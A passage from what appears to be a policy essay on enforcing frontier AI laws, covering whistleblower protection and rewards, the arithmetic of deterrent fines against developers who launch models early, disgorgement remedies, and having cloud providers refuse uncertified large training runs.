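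Employees often know about such plans in advance, but they risk their careers by reporting them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it leaves out the whistleblower protections in the draft it was based on.

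A law could pay informants as well as protect them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. California's AI law caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, so the same share would be at most $300,000, which is probably less than many frontier researchers would lose by leaving their jobs.

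Penalties need to reflect both the gain from evasion and the chance of getting caught. If a developer would gain $600 million by launching a model early and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $3 billion to make the launch unprofitable on average. California's maximum would make almost no difference. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion, half the amount needed. If inspections and informants raised the chance of detection to 60%, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough.

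A court could instead order the company to give up everything it earned from the violation and pay a multiple of that sum. This would avoid guessing the gain in advance, though a court would struggle to put a value on what a secret model contributed to later ones. Regulators could also refuse to consider the company's next model until it had corrected the violation, as they did with Volkswagen's 2016 diesels.

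Neither approach would deter a developer that expected a permanent lead or had too little money to pay. For those cases the law needs a way to physically prevent the step, for example by requiring cloud providers and data centres to refuse a very large training run unless the developer shows them the certifier's approval.
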